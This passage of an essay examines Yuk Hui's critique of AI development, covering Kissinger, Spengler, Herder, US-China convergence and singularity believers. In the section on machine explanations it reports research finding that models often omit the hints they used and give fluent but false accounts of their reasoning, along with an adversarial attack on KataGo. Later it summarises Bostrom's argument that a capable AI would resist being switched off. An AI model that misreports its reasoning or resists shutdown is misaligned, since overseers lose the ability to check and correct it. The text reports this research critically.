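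Hui wants technology to accelerate by changing direction, so that the future would "bifurcate", or branch, instead of arriving sooner. In physics, a change of direction counts as acceleration even at constant speed. Suppose a car keeps a steady speed of 20 metres per second while turning from east to north over 10 seconds. It loses 20 metres per second of eastward velocity and gains 20 of northward velocity, so by Pythagoras's theorem the total change is √(20² + 20²), or about 28.3 metres per second. Dividing by 10 seconds gives a mean acceleration of about 2.8 metres per second squared.

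The same car shows that changing direction means losing speed in the original direction. After the turn it is making no progress east. If it had turned by only 30 degrees, it would still be moving east at about 17 metres per second. If "east" stands for the kind of ability that wins wars and markets, someone who measures only that ability cannot tell a sharp turn from braking. Hui admits in the same essay that China or Russia would lose their competitive edge if they slowed their innovation. A country that turned would face the same problem unless its rivals turned too.

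The driving analogy leaves out most of what an AI researcher would need to know. A driver has a compass, but nobody has agreed on what counts as a change of direction for AI. Hui might mean the purposes people build it for, the data they train it on, the energy it uses, who owns it, or its mathematical methods. These can change separately. A hospital that uses a language model to help its nurses instead of replacing them has changed the purpose but kept the method, while a company that replaces neural networks with something cheaper but still wants to automate every office job has changed only the method.

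Hui does not identify what outside force would change AI's direction, whether a law, a public laboratory or a change in how universities train engineers. In 2019 he wrote that all of this "remains to be thought" and that people can only do it collectively. He also said that year that he does not reject machine learning. In 2020 he added that a new direction need not mean more advanced technologies, and that he was looking for new ways of knowing to respond to problems such as climate change. His proposal is therefore compatible with very different research programmes, including some that would bring superhuman machines closer.

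### American and Chinese AI

Hui stated the claim about a single line of technology most bluntly in February 2025, when he wrote that East and West now pursue domination with "the same technology, and the same philosophy of history", and that nobody can tell them apart any longer. He quoted Carl Schmitt, who thought the East had taken over Hegel's philosophy of history just as it had taken over the atomic bomb. He also cited the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose new model had just shocked the West, as a sign that states were now fighting over technology.

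In 2020, Hui described the singularity as Western and suggested that Chinese thought might offer an alternative. By 2025, he saw China as a full participant, obliged to accelerate in every field to overtake the West, and to give modernization a national label so that it seemed to be going its own way. On this later view, the line of technology is Western only in origin.

DeepSeek's technology supports his view. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, is a transformer, the type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that the leading American companies also build on. R1 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, but uses only about 37 billion of them for each piece of text. North American researchers had worked on this design, called a mixture of experts, since the early 1990s. DeepSeek's engineers made real improvements, including a way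 to compress what the model holds in memory as it reads. This helps a company that cannot legally buy the best American chips, but any American company could adopt it too.

The two countries also grade their models with the same tests. DeepSeek reported R1's score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students. R1 got 79.8 per cent and OpenAI's o1 got 79.2. Chinese researchers have written tests in Chinese, but one of them, C-Eval, uses the multiple-choice format of an earlier American test.

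People who follow the competition usually express the gap between the countries as a length of time. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated around the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Much the same gap separates open models from closed ones. Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their best models, so anyone can download and run them, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs private. Saying that one country is seven months behind another is a clear example of Hui's time-axis. But the statement makes sense only because Chinese companies chose to work on the same tasks as American ones. Their short lag shows how quickly they can learn from published research and rival products.

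Their aims are also similar. OpenAI and DeepSeek both say they want to build artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people across most kinds of mental work. In a September 2025 speech, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further and treated general intelligence as a step towards superintelligence. He called the last stage, in which AI learns to improve itself, "self-iteration", an idea close to Good's intelligence explosion. Hui could take the speech as proof that Chinese business has adopted a Western story, but someone who accepts Good's reasoning could equally say it proves that people from any culture can find that reasoning persuasive.

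The American and Chinese governments resemble each other less. The American AI plan of July 2025 was titled "Winning the Race" and aimed at global dominance. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 was mostly about putting AI to use, with a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of devices and software agents by 2027. Hui would still place both plans on the same axis, because spreading a technology through factories and clinics is also modernization, but the Chinese plan does not depend on reaching a singularity.

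Trump and Xi met in September 2026 and set up regular talks on AI, but their governments gave the talks different names. The White House called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the two leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but China's statement of 26 September called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Xinhua, the state news agency, had also used the term "AI" a few days before the summit, in the headline *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

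The American government had thus named the whole technology after what Hui regards as the end of the axis, while the Chinese government had declined to do so in its own documents. Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) describes "superintelligence" as the Trump administration's preferred term. In the November speech that Reuters covers, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that the two countries' approaches "will not always converge". He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which they could hardly do unless their models were similar.

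A name is weak evidence of a philosophy of history, and Chinese officials may have had tactical reasons for choosing theirs. Still, the evidence for Hui's 2025 claim is uneven. It is strong for the technology and fairly strong for the companies' aims, but much weaker for the idea that both states see history the same way.

### Do methods converge because they work?

Even if American and Chinese AI matched perfectly, we could not tell from the match alone what caused it. Hui attributes it to modernization, through which everyone learned to want the same things. Engineers would more likely say that transformers spread because they work, as wheels and antibiotics did. Hui's own sources support the engineers' explanation.

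In *Culture and technics*, first published in French in 1965, Simondon (2015) argues that industry changed the relation between technology and culture. Before industry, each people had its own plough and its own way of drawing water, with a pump, an Archimedean screw or a team of oxen. The results were roughly equivalent, so each technique could stay within the culture that taught it. Industrial techniques act on an environment that many peoples share, and their effects cross every cultural border. Simondon thinks that when small groups reject technology in the name of culture, they are usually facing the techniques of a more powerful group. He describes this as a conflict between two levels of technique.

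He also noticed that culture is much more visible in finished products than in their parts. People buy cars for prestige and escape, so manufacturers add many features that have little to do with driving. But very different products contain identical components, and physics and chemistry determine what a component can do. Silicon, one of his examples, comes from ordinary flint but is useful in electronics only after people have made it extremely pure.

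Chatbots fit this description well. Chinese rules from 2023 require them to uphold "core socialist values", and American companies train theirs to be polite in a recognizably American way. Both kinds run on silicon chips that mostly multiply large tables of numbers. What Hui calls monotechnology would then be mostly a fact about components, since silicon conducts electricity the same way under any cosmology.

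*Leroi-Gourhan and the Object of Technology* describes a similar distinction in the work of the archaeologist André Leroi-Gourhan, whom Hui cites alongside Simondon. Leroi-Gourhan separated the "tendency" in a technical object from the "fact". The tendency is the general solution that materials and bodies favour, such as putting a handle on a cutting stone. The fact is the particular form one group gives that solution. On this view, unrelated peoples often arrive at the same solution, but the details of how they make it reflect their cultures.

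Hui thinks Simondon was too optimistic. Simondon hoped that better technology would help overcome the antagonism between technology and culture. Hui replies that in colonization, differences in technology also maintained differences in power. He adds that Simondon's critique never got beyond the Western humanism he had inherited. Both objections have some force, but neither shows that components vary with culture, since a steam engine obeys thermodynamics even when a colonial power uses it to dominate people.

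*Introduction to Simondon* presents Simondon's essay as part of a programme of education that would bring technology back into culture. Simondon wanted children to learn technical thinking earlier and alongside their cultural inheritance. He was not trying to prove that all societies must end up with the same machines, so someone could accept everything he says about components and still agree with Hui that people should choose more deliberately what to build from them.

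Whether a method "works" also depends on its purpose and setting. Craftsmen in ancient Mexico made small clay animals with wheels, yet their societies did not use carts, probably because they had no animals to pull them. Transformers likewise depend on their setting. They suit graphics chips, which do many simple calculations at once and which companies had developed for video games. The AI researcher Sara Hooker (2020) called this the "hardware lottery". She argued that an idea may win because it fits the available machines, while a better idea fails for lack of suitable ones.

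Soviet computing shows how a line of technology can end without losing a fair contest. In 1958 engineers at Moscow State University built the Setun, a computer that used three values instead of the usual two. The factory made about fifty before stopping production in 1965. At the end of the decade the Soviet government decided to copy the IBM System/360, largely to gain access to its existing software. The copies could run those programs, but that does not show that two-valued machines would have been better if Soviet engineers had spent as much on three-valued ones. Hui would call this synchronization, which is an accurate term in this case.

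Rivalry may also lead governments to adopt the same technology, even if they don't share a philosophy and the method isn't the best one. Hui quotes Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will dominate the world. If two governments believe this, each will copy whatever seems to give the other an advantage, even if both would prefer to build something else.

The similarity of today's models doesn't show which explanation is right, because engineers in both countries read the same papers. Independent invention would be much better evidence. If two groups with no contact settled on the same design, as peoples in Eurasia and the Americas separately developed irrigation, the problem probably shaped the design more than either culture did. There are hardly any such cases in modern AI. American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022,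 may slowly create one. If Chinese engineers come to rely on different chips and their methods drift away from American ones without getting worse, then the earlier similarity was due in large part to shared equipment. If they build unfamiliar chips and still end up with much the same networks, Simondon's explanation becomes more plausible.

Researchers could also test the alternatives directly, which would require giving a neglected approach money and time comparable to what transformers have had and judging it by standards its supporters accept. The result would count in Hui's favour if the approach succeeded after years without funding, and against him if it failed even by those standards.

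The purposes need a separate test, because efficiency explains how people pursue a goal better than it explains why they chose it. Suppose a community wanted AI for a purpose other than profit or national power, such as keeping a minority language in daily use with little electricity. If its engineers tried several methods and chose a small transformer, the method would have spread to a different purpose as easily as it spread across the Pacific. If they found that another method served them better, they would have produced a working example of technodiversity.

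## What did Kissinger say about AI and the Enlightenment, and how did Hui reply?

Hui wrote his 2019 essay on the global time-axis as a reply to Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state. In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, an essay for The Atlantic, Kissinger (2018) argued that AI could end the period in which people expected to understand the world through their own reason. That period began with the Enlightenment, the mainly eighteenth-century movement whose writers wanted people to test tradition and authority by reason. Kissinger's worry is close to Vinge's view that we could not foresee what minds greater than ours would do, though Kissinger does not use the word "singularity". He also feared that we might not understand what AI had done even afterwards.

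### Kissinger's essay of 2018

Kissinger came to the subject by chance, at a conference session on AI that he had nearly skipped about three years earlier. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021), he recalled that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had stood in the doorway and urged him to go back in. The speaker described AlphaGo, a program that would soon challenge the best players of the board game Go. In 2016 it beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol with moves that no human had thought of. A later program, AlphaZero, started with only the rules of chess and played against itself for a few hours. Kissinger wrote that it had by then reached a level that had taken human beings 1,500 years to reach. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee had first trained on records of human games, though Kissinger thought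 it had learned in the same way as AlphaZero.

Kissinger places these programs in a history of knowledge in which the printing press let people search for empirical knowledge instead of relying on religious doctrine, and the Age of Reason gradually replaced the Age of Religion. The internet then weakened the habits of the Age of Reason, because people use it to look up what they need at the moment and seldom ask about history or philosophy. He expected AI to go further because it also makes judgments. Ordinary automation, he wrote, pursues goals that people set, while AI "establishes its own objectives". His main example contradicts this, since he says himself that a Go program's only purpose is to win, and its programmers chose that purpose. AlphaGo did develop its own methods of winning, and the essay's better arguments are about methods like these, which nobody designed.

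One of the three dangers Kissinger names is that a machine may misread its instructions because it lacks context. His example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 to talk like a 19-year-old girl. It soon produced racist and sexist messages. People disagree about what "offensive" means, so the programmers had no shared definition to give it. For the same reason, he doubts that anyone can make AI safe by requiring it to be "ethical" or "reasonable".

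Kissinger also warns that AI may change people while doing what they want. He says that Go players used to hope the game would teach them about the rest of life, and that a program that plays only to win changes the game for everyone who studies it. He asks whether children should learn their values by talking with algorithms, and he fears that people who treat calculation as thought will lose the ability to think.

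The last danger is that a machine may reach the right result without being able to explain it. Kissinger imagines a driverless car that has to choose between killing a grandparent and killing a child. If someone asked why the car chose as it did, the true answer might be that it followed mathematical principles, or that its makers had trained it to act and not to explain. Kissinger says that every civilization has had some way of explaining the world, and that the most difficult and important question is what will happen to human consciousness if AI surpasses people's ability to explain.

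Kissinger concludes that the Enlightenment began with philosophical ideas spread by a new technology, whereas our period has produced "a potentially dominating technology in search of a guiding philosophy". He notes that other countries have made AI a national project and asks the United States to give it a high priority, above all to relate it to humanistic traditions. He suggests a presidential commission of eminent thinkers.

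### What the later books kept and changed

Kissinger returned to these questions in two books he wrote with people from the technology world. The first was *The Age of AI* (2021), with Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. In a review, the political scientist Joseph Nye (2021) said the book's warning was about the primacy human reason has had since the dawn of the Enlightenment. By then Kissinger spoke less about the Enlightenment ending. At the Council on Foreign Relations he called AI both a force for good and a cause for worry, and expected its impact to be as great as the Enlightenment's. After ChatGPT came out, he and his co-authors said that nothing had shaken up human thinking so much since the invention of printing, a view Roger Berkowitz (2023) quotes in *The New Human-Machine World*.

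Kissinger changed his advice to governments more than his diagnosis. In 2018 he had asked for an American commission, and in 2021 he also wanted talks with China. He recalled the seminars at Harvard, MIT and Caltech where academics had worked out the ideas behind nuclear arms control. He said nuclear weapons had been easier to negotiate about because they were large and people could count them. He also saw that warning a rival about a danger may teach the rival something it has not yet developed.

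The second book, *Genesis* (Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt, 2024), came out a year after Kissinger's death. According to The Washington Times (2024), Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, finished it. Publishers Weekly (2024), which criticized the book for thin evidence, quotes its warning that AI might bring back "a premodern acceptance of unexplained authority". In the same passage, Kissinger and colleagues ask whether humanity is on the threshold of a "dark enlightenment". They also describe a security dilemma, in which each society makes the others less safe by trying to secure its own lead. In the foreword, the historian Niall Ferguson says that Kissinger's last project was to start talks between the United States and China on limiting AI weapons.

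### Has the Enlightenment ended?

Hui first gave his reply as a lecture in New York on 1 October 2018. The lecture announcement, e-flux's *What Begins After the End of Enlightenment?* (2018), says Kissinger has joined the *Gegenaufklärer*, the opponents of the Enlightenment, and also the "Dark Aufklärer", an allusion to the neoreactionary Dark Enlightenment. In the essay, Hui only asks whether Kissinger has joined them. The answer is surely no, because Kissinger announces the end of the Enlightenment with regret.

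Hui's main objection is that the Enlightenment has not ended. The French philosophers of the eighteenth century wanted to spread universal values, and only modern technology could carry those values around the world. Hui uses the media theorist Marshall McLuhan's phrase "the medium is the message" to describe how technology, which once carried Enlightenment ideas, has replaced them as the knowledge that people trust to bring progress. People who have never read Voltaire can still come to believe, by getting a new phone every two years, that the future consists of better devices. On this view, the technology Kissinger describes already has a philosophy and does not need to look for one.

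Hui is not consistent about this. Later in the essay he writes that technology "has ended or accomplished the Enlightenment" and that this creates the need for a new guiding philosophy, which is what Kissinger said. Hui can reconcile the two statements with Heidegger's idea that an end may be a completion, but then he disagrees with Kissinger less than he first seems to.

The two men also mean different things by "Enlightenment". Hui means a project of universal progress through technology. Kissinger means a habit of mind, which Kant described in 1784 when he urged people to use their own understanding without someone else's guidance. People fail to do this, Kant wrote, when they let a book understand for them, a pastor act as their conscience and a doctor choose their diet. Someone who now uses a chatbot for all three is taking part in the project Hui describes but has given up the habit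 Kant described. Hui gives good evidence that the technology is spreading, but the habit could still die out.

### The Enlightenment as a political movement

Hui also objects that Kissinger presents the Enlightenment as a purely intellectual movement. Kissinger credits the printing press with spreading it, to which Hui adds the ships, maps and weapons with which Europeans colonized other continents. Hui says the Enlightenment placed the West at the centre of the world as the source of universal values. He also complains that Kissinger asks computer scientists to learn the history of philosophy without saying which history or which philosophy.

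The complaint is fair, because Kissinger presents a history of Europe as one of "all human history". He says that civilizations have explained the world through religion in the Middle Ages, reason in the Enlightenment, history in the nineteenth century and ideology in the twentieth.

Kissinger's essay mentions colonization once, in a line that Hui does not discuss. Kissinger asks whether human history might go the way of the Incas, who faced a Spanish culture they found incomprehensible and even awe-inspiring. The comparison puts all of humanity, including Americans, in the position of the colonized. Hui could have made good use of it, because it shows a Western statesman beginning to worry about incomprehensible power when it might be used against his own society.

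Hui also ties empire too closely to the Enlightenment. Spain conquered the Incas in the 1530s, well before the Enlightenment, and some leading Enlightenment writers, including Diderot and Kant, condemned European conquest. Hui is careful to be fair to Voltaire, who praised China's four-thousand-year-old culture and an emperor expert in astronomy.

### Spengler and the export of technology

Hui then connects Kissinger with Oswald Spengler, the German author of *The Decline of the West*, who believed that civilizations grow and die like organisms. Hui considers the similarity between them "far from coincidental". Kissinger wrote his undergraduate thesis at Harvard on Spengler, Toynbee and Kant. Hui quotes a passage in which the young Kissinger says that no civilization has yet been permanent and calls this "the fatedness of history".

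Hui is mainly interested in Spengler's short book *Man and Technics* (1931). Spengler wrote there that the "white" peoples had made a decisive mistake at the end of the nineteenth century by offering their technical knowledge to the whole world instead of keeping it to themselves. He added that the Japanese had become such good technicians that their teachers could learn from them. Hui does not share Spengler's regret, but he uses the example of Japan to show that the West lost its exclusive hold on modern technology by spreading it.

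This is little help in understanding Kissinger's essay, in which he never mentions China or regrets that anyone shared technology. His thesis is also weak evidence, because it was about determinism and freedom. In it he used Kant to argue, against Spengler, that people experience themselves as free even though civilizations perish. Spengler feared that other peoples would understand the machines, whereas Kissinger feared that nobody would, which could have worried him even if no machine had ever left America.

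Spengler's complaint fits Kissinger's co-author, Schmidt, better. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Schmidt praised the Trump administration for restricting China's access to the most advanced chipmaking equipment. A government that imposes such controls agrees with Spengler that a country should guard its technical knowledge, though it need not share his views on race.

Hui also quotes a 1933 book in which Spengler says that the Indians and the Chinese are too old and rigid ever to play an independent role among the great powers. China has since proved him wrong. But Spengler also thought that war was the only response to the crisis of his time, and Hui asks whether competition over AI and space technology could lead to such a war now.

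### The call for a national priority

At the start of his essay, Hui asks why Kissinger, writing about the fate of reason, ends by calling on the United States to make AI research an immediate national concern. Hui's summary is a little unfair, since Kissinger was mainly asking people to think about AI and wanted thinkers on the commission he proposed.

American officials read Kissinger's article much as Hui did, however. VentureBeat (2018), citing The New York Times, reported in August that Defense Secretary Jim Mattis had sent President Trump a memo urging him to create a national AI strategy like China's. Mattis warned that the United States was not keeping pace, recommended a presidential commission and quoted the article. Hui does not mention this story, which came out five weeks before his lecture, although it supports his reading better than Kissinger's student thesis does.

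Congress established a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the same year, according to NSCAI (2020). Schmidt led it, and its members included Andy Jassy, then the head of Amazon's cloud business, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. In February 2019, a few weeks after Hui's essay appeared, Trump signed an order meant to keep America dominant in AI. A day later, the Pentagon released a strategy that described a "destabilizing" Chinese threat, according to Axios' *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* (2019). Within months, Kissinger's request to relate AI to humanistic traditions had become part of the case for an arms race, though his essay did not cause all this.

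Hui's point that a state loses its edge if it slows down alone applies to this race too. He adds that citizens become cynical as systems they can't influence take over their roles. Kissinger later described much the same trap as a security dilemma. In 2021 he also said that a technological lead is not decisive if a country cannot explain to itself what the lead is for, which is close to Hui's own view. They differ over the remedy. Kissinger wanted rival governments to agree on limits, which they can do while still believing in the race. Hui wants people to stop measuring progress by a single line of technological development, which would take much longer and may not happen.

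### Herder's pluralism

Hui looks for the missing philosophy in the work of Johann Gottfried von Herder, a Lutheran clergyman who studied under Kant and mentored Goethe. In a book-length essay of 1774, Herder argued that the experiences, values and feelings of different cultures are irreducibly diverse. He accused Voltaire of being too eager to classify other cultures and generalize about them, as if applying the methods of science. Hui concludes that nobody can measure a people's knowledge, or its relation to the earth, by its progress in modern technology.

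Many historians regard Herder as a founder of German nationalism, and Hui admits that both reactionaries and revolutionaries can appeal to pluralism. He relies on the philosophers Isaiah Berlin, Charles Taylor and Hans-Georg Gadamer, who read Herder more generously. In the reading Hui adopts, Herder defends the importance of place and the equality of all cultures without claiming that each culture has a fixed essence.

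One of these readings shows how easily nationalists can use such ideas. In a May 1941 lecture at the German Institute in occupied Paris, Gadamer praised Herder for freeing people from the prejudices of the French Enlightenment. Hui mentions the lecture in a note but does not comment on the date. He says the three readings are only a first step. He hopes the differences between peoples will change how they all use technology, and does not want them to withdraw into separate groups that try to feel sympathy for one another.

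Herder shows that a pluralist need not be a nationalist, but he is less helpful on machines. We can admire two epic poems as expressions of two ways of life without ranking them, but when two Go programs play each other, one wins. A pluralist can still ask whether the game is worth playing and, as Kissinger also asked about Go, whether winning is the only reason to play it.

In his conclusion, Hui takes Kissinger's claim as "an invitation to think beyond the end of the Enlightenment". He ends by quoting Kissinger's warning that we may find we started too late.

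### Can people still ask a machine for its reasons?

Hui does not discuss Kissinger's argument about decisions that nobody can explain. It starts from the assumption that machines will make some decisions better than people do, so people will have good reason to follow their advice. If people cannot understand the grounds for the advice, they can only take it on trust or refuse it. As this happens with more decisions, a society that governed itself by giving reasons will come to depend on authority. The argument doesn't depend on any view of the West or the direction of history, or on an intelligence explosion, because Kissinger assumes only that machines will find solutions at least marginally different from ours.

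Hui comes nearest to an answer when he remarks that it would be tragic to mistake rationality for strict and rigid reasoning. He could have developed this with the *Zhuangzi*, the source of his story about the butcher. The book also tells of a wheelwright who cannot put his skill into words or teach it even to his son. Kissinger's demand for stated reasons would then look like the preference of one tradition. But the wheelwright's customers don't need his reasons, because they can see whether the wheel runs well.

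Much modern knowledge consists of knowing that something works without knowing why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone found out how it relieves pain. Kissinger's own example, which he gave to the Council on Foreign Relations in 2021, was halicin, an antibiotic that MIT researchers had discovered using a neural network. He said they knew it worked but not why. In fact, their 2020 paper gave evidence that halicin disrupts the flow of protons across bacterial membranes. It was harder to explain why the network had picked that molecule, but the researchers didn't need to know that to test it on bacteria and mice.

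People can also learn from a machine's moves without an explanation of them. Kissinger asked whether humans could learn AlphaGo's moves once they had seen them. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined millions of moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021 and found that the players made much better decisions and tried more new moves after AI had surpassed them. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted ideas from AlphaZero that were missing from human chess and taught them to four grandmasters, who then did better at finding the program's moves.

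However, a machine's success can mislead people when nobody knows how the machine achieves it. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, mostly because KataGo misjudges groups of stones that form a ring. Nobody could have seen this weakness from KataGo's long record of victories, but good amateurs can learn to exploit it and win.

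Kissinger's argument therefore still holds after Hui's reply, but it applies to fewer decisions than he thought. It is strongest when people cannot test the result, or can test it only when it is too late. If a machine advises a general to strike first, the general cannot fight the war both ways to check the advice. In such cases people need to be able to inspect the machine's reasoning.

AlphaGo gave no reasons for its moves. Since 2018, many language models have begun to write out a chain of thought, a series of steps in ordinary language, before they answer, but these steps don't always show how the model reached its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested how far people can rely on them by adding hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25 per cent of the time, compared with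 39 per cent for DeepSeek's R1. Another team at Anthropic traced what happened inside a smaller model when it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one.

Both companies have since replaced these models, so the percentages do not describe the models of 2026. But the experiments show a problem that Kissinger did not foresee. He imagined a machine that would say it could not explain its decision, so people would know they were taking the decision on trust. A fluent explanation that leaves out the real reason is more dangerous, because people may believe they have checked the decision.

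In July 2025, about forty researchers from institutions including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic warned that even this partial view could disappear. New training methods might make the written steps less faithful, or models might stop reasoning in words at all. The researchers asked developers to consider this when deciding how to build and train models. Keeping a model's reasoning readable may slow a company's progress, and the company will be less willing to accept that if it believes, as Hui says states do, that it must not fall behind.

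## Whose belief in the singularity is being criticised?

People who expect machines to surpass human intelligence disagree about whether this is desirable, and some of the best-known believers in an intelligence explosion want to prevent it. Hui mostly writes as if they all agreed. He calls them transhumanists in some essays, neoreactionaries in others, and sometimes both in one sentence, though the people he has in mind want very different things.

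### What the believers want

Kurzweil and other transhumanists expect people to merge with their machines and live as long as they like. Kurzweil thinks that by the end of this century the machine part of people's minds will outdo what the brain can manage alone by a factor of trillions of trillions. Anyone who expects to survive such a change has to believe that a mind can do without its original body. Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*, an encyclopedia entry for anthropologists, treats this belief as central to the movement's argument. Transhumanists hold that the mind reduces to its biochemistry, and then to information, which they consider more basic.

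Nick Land, a British philosopher who lives in Shanghai, expects capitalism and machine intelligence to speed each other up until they escape human control, and he welcomes this. "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future", he wrote in "Meltdown", an essay of the 1990s. Neoreaction is also called the Dark Enlightenment, after a series of his later blog posts. Curtis Yarvin, who blogged as Mencius Moldbug, wants to replace democracy with a state run like a business. He uses the term "the Cathedral" for the universities and newspapers that he thinks enforce progressive opinion. In 2025, Hui attributed to neoreactionaries a vision of a superintelligence replacing politics. This fits Land better than Yarvin, whose ruler would be human.

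The investor Peter Thiel, who has backed Yarvin's software company, mainly wants to preserve the West. In a paper for a 2004 conference, he argued that the attacks of 11 September 2001 showed that the Enlightenment's political heritage was inadequate. In 2009 he wrote that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible, and looked for freedom in cyberspace, outer space and the oceans. He is less sure about AI. In *On the Unhappy Consciousness of Neoreactionaries*, Hui (2017) quotes Thiel's comparison of strong AI to "a cosmic lottery ticket", which might bring utopia or machines that replace us. The comparison comes from *Zero to One* (2014), where Thiel also says that computers will complement people for the foreseeable future and that replacement is a worry for the twenty-second century.

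Bostrom and Yudkowsky treat an intelligence explosion as a danger. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a machine with almost any goal would have reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, so a very capable machine could destroy humanity without hating anyone. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building such a machine would kill everyone, and they want governments to agree to stop its development.

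### Whom Hui names

Hui's 2017 essay on neoreaction is about Thiel, Yarvin and Land. He attributes a "transhumanist position" to Land. Later that year he wrote that Thiel aspired to "a transhumanist futurism". In January 2019 he named Land as a recent opponent of the Enlightenment and said that neoreactionaries and transhumanists together celebrate AI. In 2020 he gave Kurzweil and Thiel as his two examples of transhumanists, although Kurzweil wants to overcome death for everyone and Thiel's political writings are about saving one civilization. In February 2025 he returned to Thiel, Yarvin and Land and added two politically powerful allies, J. D. Vance and Elon Musk. That September he was still setting technodiversity against Silicon Valley's transhumanist ideology, according to HOLO's *Yuk Hui Yearns for Substance over Spectacle in Digital Art* (2025).

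Hui does not mention Bostrom in any of these essays. He mentions Yudkowsky once, in a note to the 2017 essay that recommends a book by Philip Sandifer and lists neoreaction's "main thinkers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Land, and especially Mencius Moldbug". Including Yudkowsky is a mistake. Some early neoreactionaries read and commented on his website LessWrong, but he has firmly rejected their politics. The note is the only place in these essays where Hui mentions a researcher who fears superintelligence, and he counts that researcher among its admirers.

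### Why neoreactionaries want a way out of politics

Hui explains neoreaction with Hegel's idea of the "unhappy consciousness", a mind that feels a contradiction in itself but cannot resolve it. For Thiel, the contradiction is that the Enlightenment made the West rich and inventive but also left it open to attack. Yarvin's contradiction is that he calls himself a Jacobite, a defender of the divine right of kings, yet his model ruler is Frederick the Great of Prussia, who rejected divine right and sheltered Voltaire.

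Hui thinks both men are really reacting to the end of Western privilege. The West started globalization and profited from it for a few hundred years, until other countries acquired the same industries and weapons. Land's enthusiasm for Shanghai, Hong Kong and Singapore fits this reading. He sees them as places that gave up politics for productivity. Hui calls this outlook "sinofuturism", the fantasy that China takes up new technology without resistance while political correctness holds the West back. He compares the neoreactionaries with the German "reactionary modernists" between the world wars, who combined Romantic politics with a love of machines. He says the singularity now serves as a technological solution to politics of any kind.

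By 2025 the movement had reached the White House through Vance, whom Hui describes as close to both Yarvin and Thiel. Hui doubts that power will end the movement's unhappiness. He discusses the French theorist René Girard, whom Thiel and Vance both admire. Girard argued that communities restore peace by turning on a scapegoat, but Hui suspects that blaming immigrants or China only prolongs the contradiction.

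This is a convincing account of why some rich and powerful people might hope for a singularity. It doesn't apply to anyone who expects one for other reasons, and Hui partly admits this. In 2017 he wrote that resisting the neoreactionaries does not mean that "we should completely reject the possibility of a superintelligence". He rejected surrender to a future that technology has already determined, and Yudkowsky would agree with him.

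### Are the anti-humanists humanists?

Land's admirers consider themselves anti-humanists because they welcome a process that may wipe out humanity. In 2019 Hui replied that their desire for acceleration and catastrophe reveals "an extreme humanism fighting to save itself through massive destruction". By humanism he means the habit of treating "the human" as a universal standard and everything else as material for human purposes.

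Hui starts from the neoreactionaries' hope for what follows the catastrophe, which he compares to two hexagrams of the *Book of Changes*, Pi and Tai, in which extreme bad luck turns into good. (The book usually puts Tai first, but a common Chinese saying uses Hui's order.) They expect an intelligence explosion to force the West to reinvent itself, so the destruction is for the sake of something human that will survive it. Hui also borrows a criticism from the philosopher Robin Mackay, who says that this kind of accelerationism assumes an original desire will flow free of power once capitalism has dissolved every institution. People who believed that nothing of value would survive would have no reason to look forward to the explosion.

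Hui made a similar argument about transhumanism in *Cybernetics for the Twenty-First Century* (Lovink, 2019), an interview published in September 2019. Transhumanists believe that people can replace and enhance the whole body. Hui called their apparent wish to get rid of the human "only camouflage". A person who treats even their own body as something to redesign is continuing and extending the modern project of mastering nature.

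The argument fits Kurzweil, but it does not expose him, because he never claimed to be an anti-humanist. He says that our descendants will keep their human essence even if they become clouds of tiny robots. The argument also fits Thiel, who wants to save the West. It is much less convincing about Land, who predicts a future with no human beings left to benefit. Vaccari classifies Kurzweil and Land more plausibly than Hui does, calling Land's singularity the anti-humanist version of Kurzweil's "cozy, humanist narrative".

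An essay on the blog of CASTAC (2017), a group of anthropologists who study science and technology, criticizes humanism itself. Secular and spiritual humanists both put human beings at the centre of the cosmos and take human flourishing as the goal. The essay asks why flourishing should be human, or why anything should flourish. Transhumanists who took that question seriously would have to give up the humanist standard that Hui says they secretly keep. Hui could answer that these transhumanists are still human beings deciding what the universe is for. But then every view anyone holds would count as humanism, and the charge would apply equally to Land and to a Daoist.

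Land may also offer little to refute. Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), a polemic against him, suggests that he has made his position immune to reasons. Bostrom and Yudkowsky do give reasons, and the charge of extreme humanism hardly applies to them. They want human beings to stay alive, which is ordinary humanism, and they do not expect to gain anything from the catastrophe.

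### Vaccari's case against Kurzweil

Hui names Kurzweil but seldom examines his writing. Vaccari examines it in a 2020 article, the most detailed attempt to apply cosmotechnics to the singularity. He treats belief in the singularity as Silicon Valley's own cosmotechnics, a view of the universe and of how people should behave.

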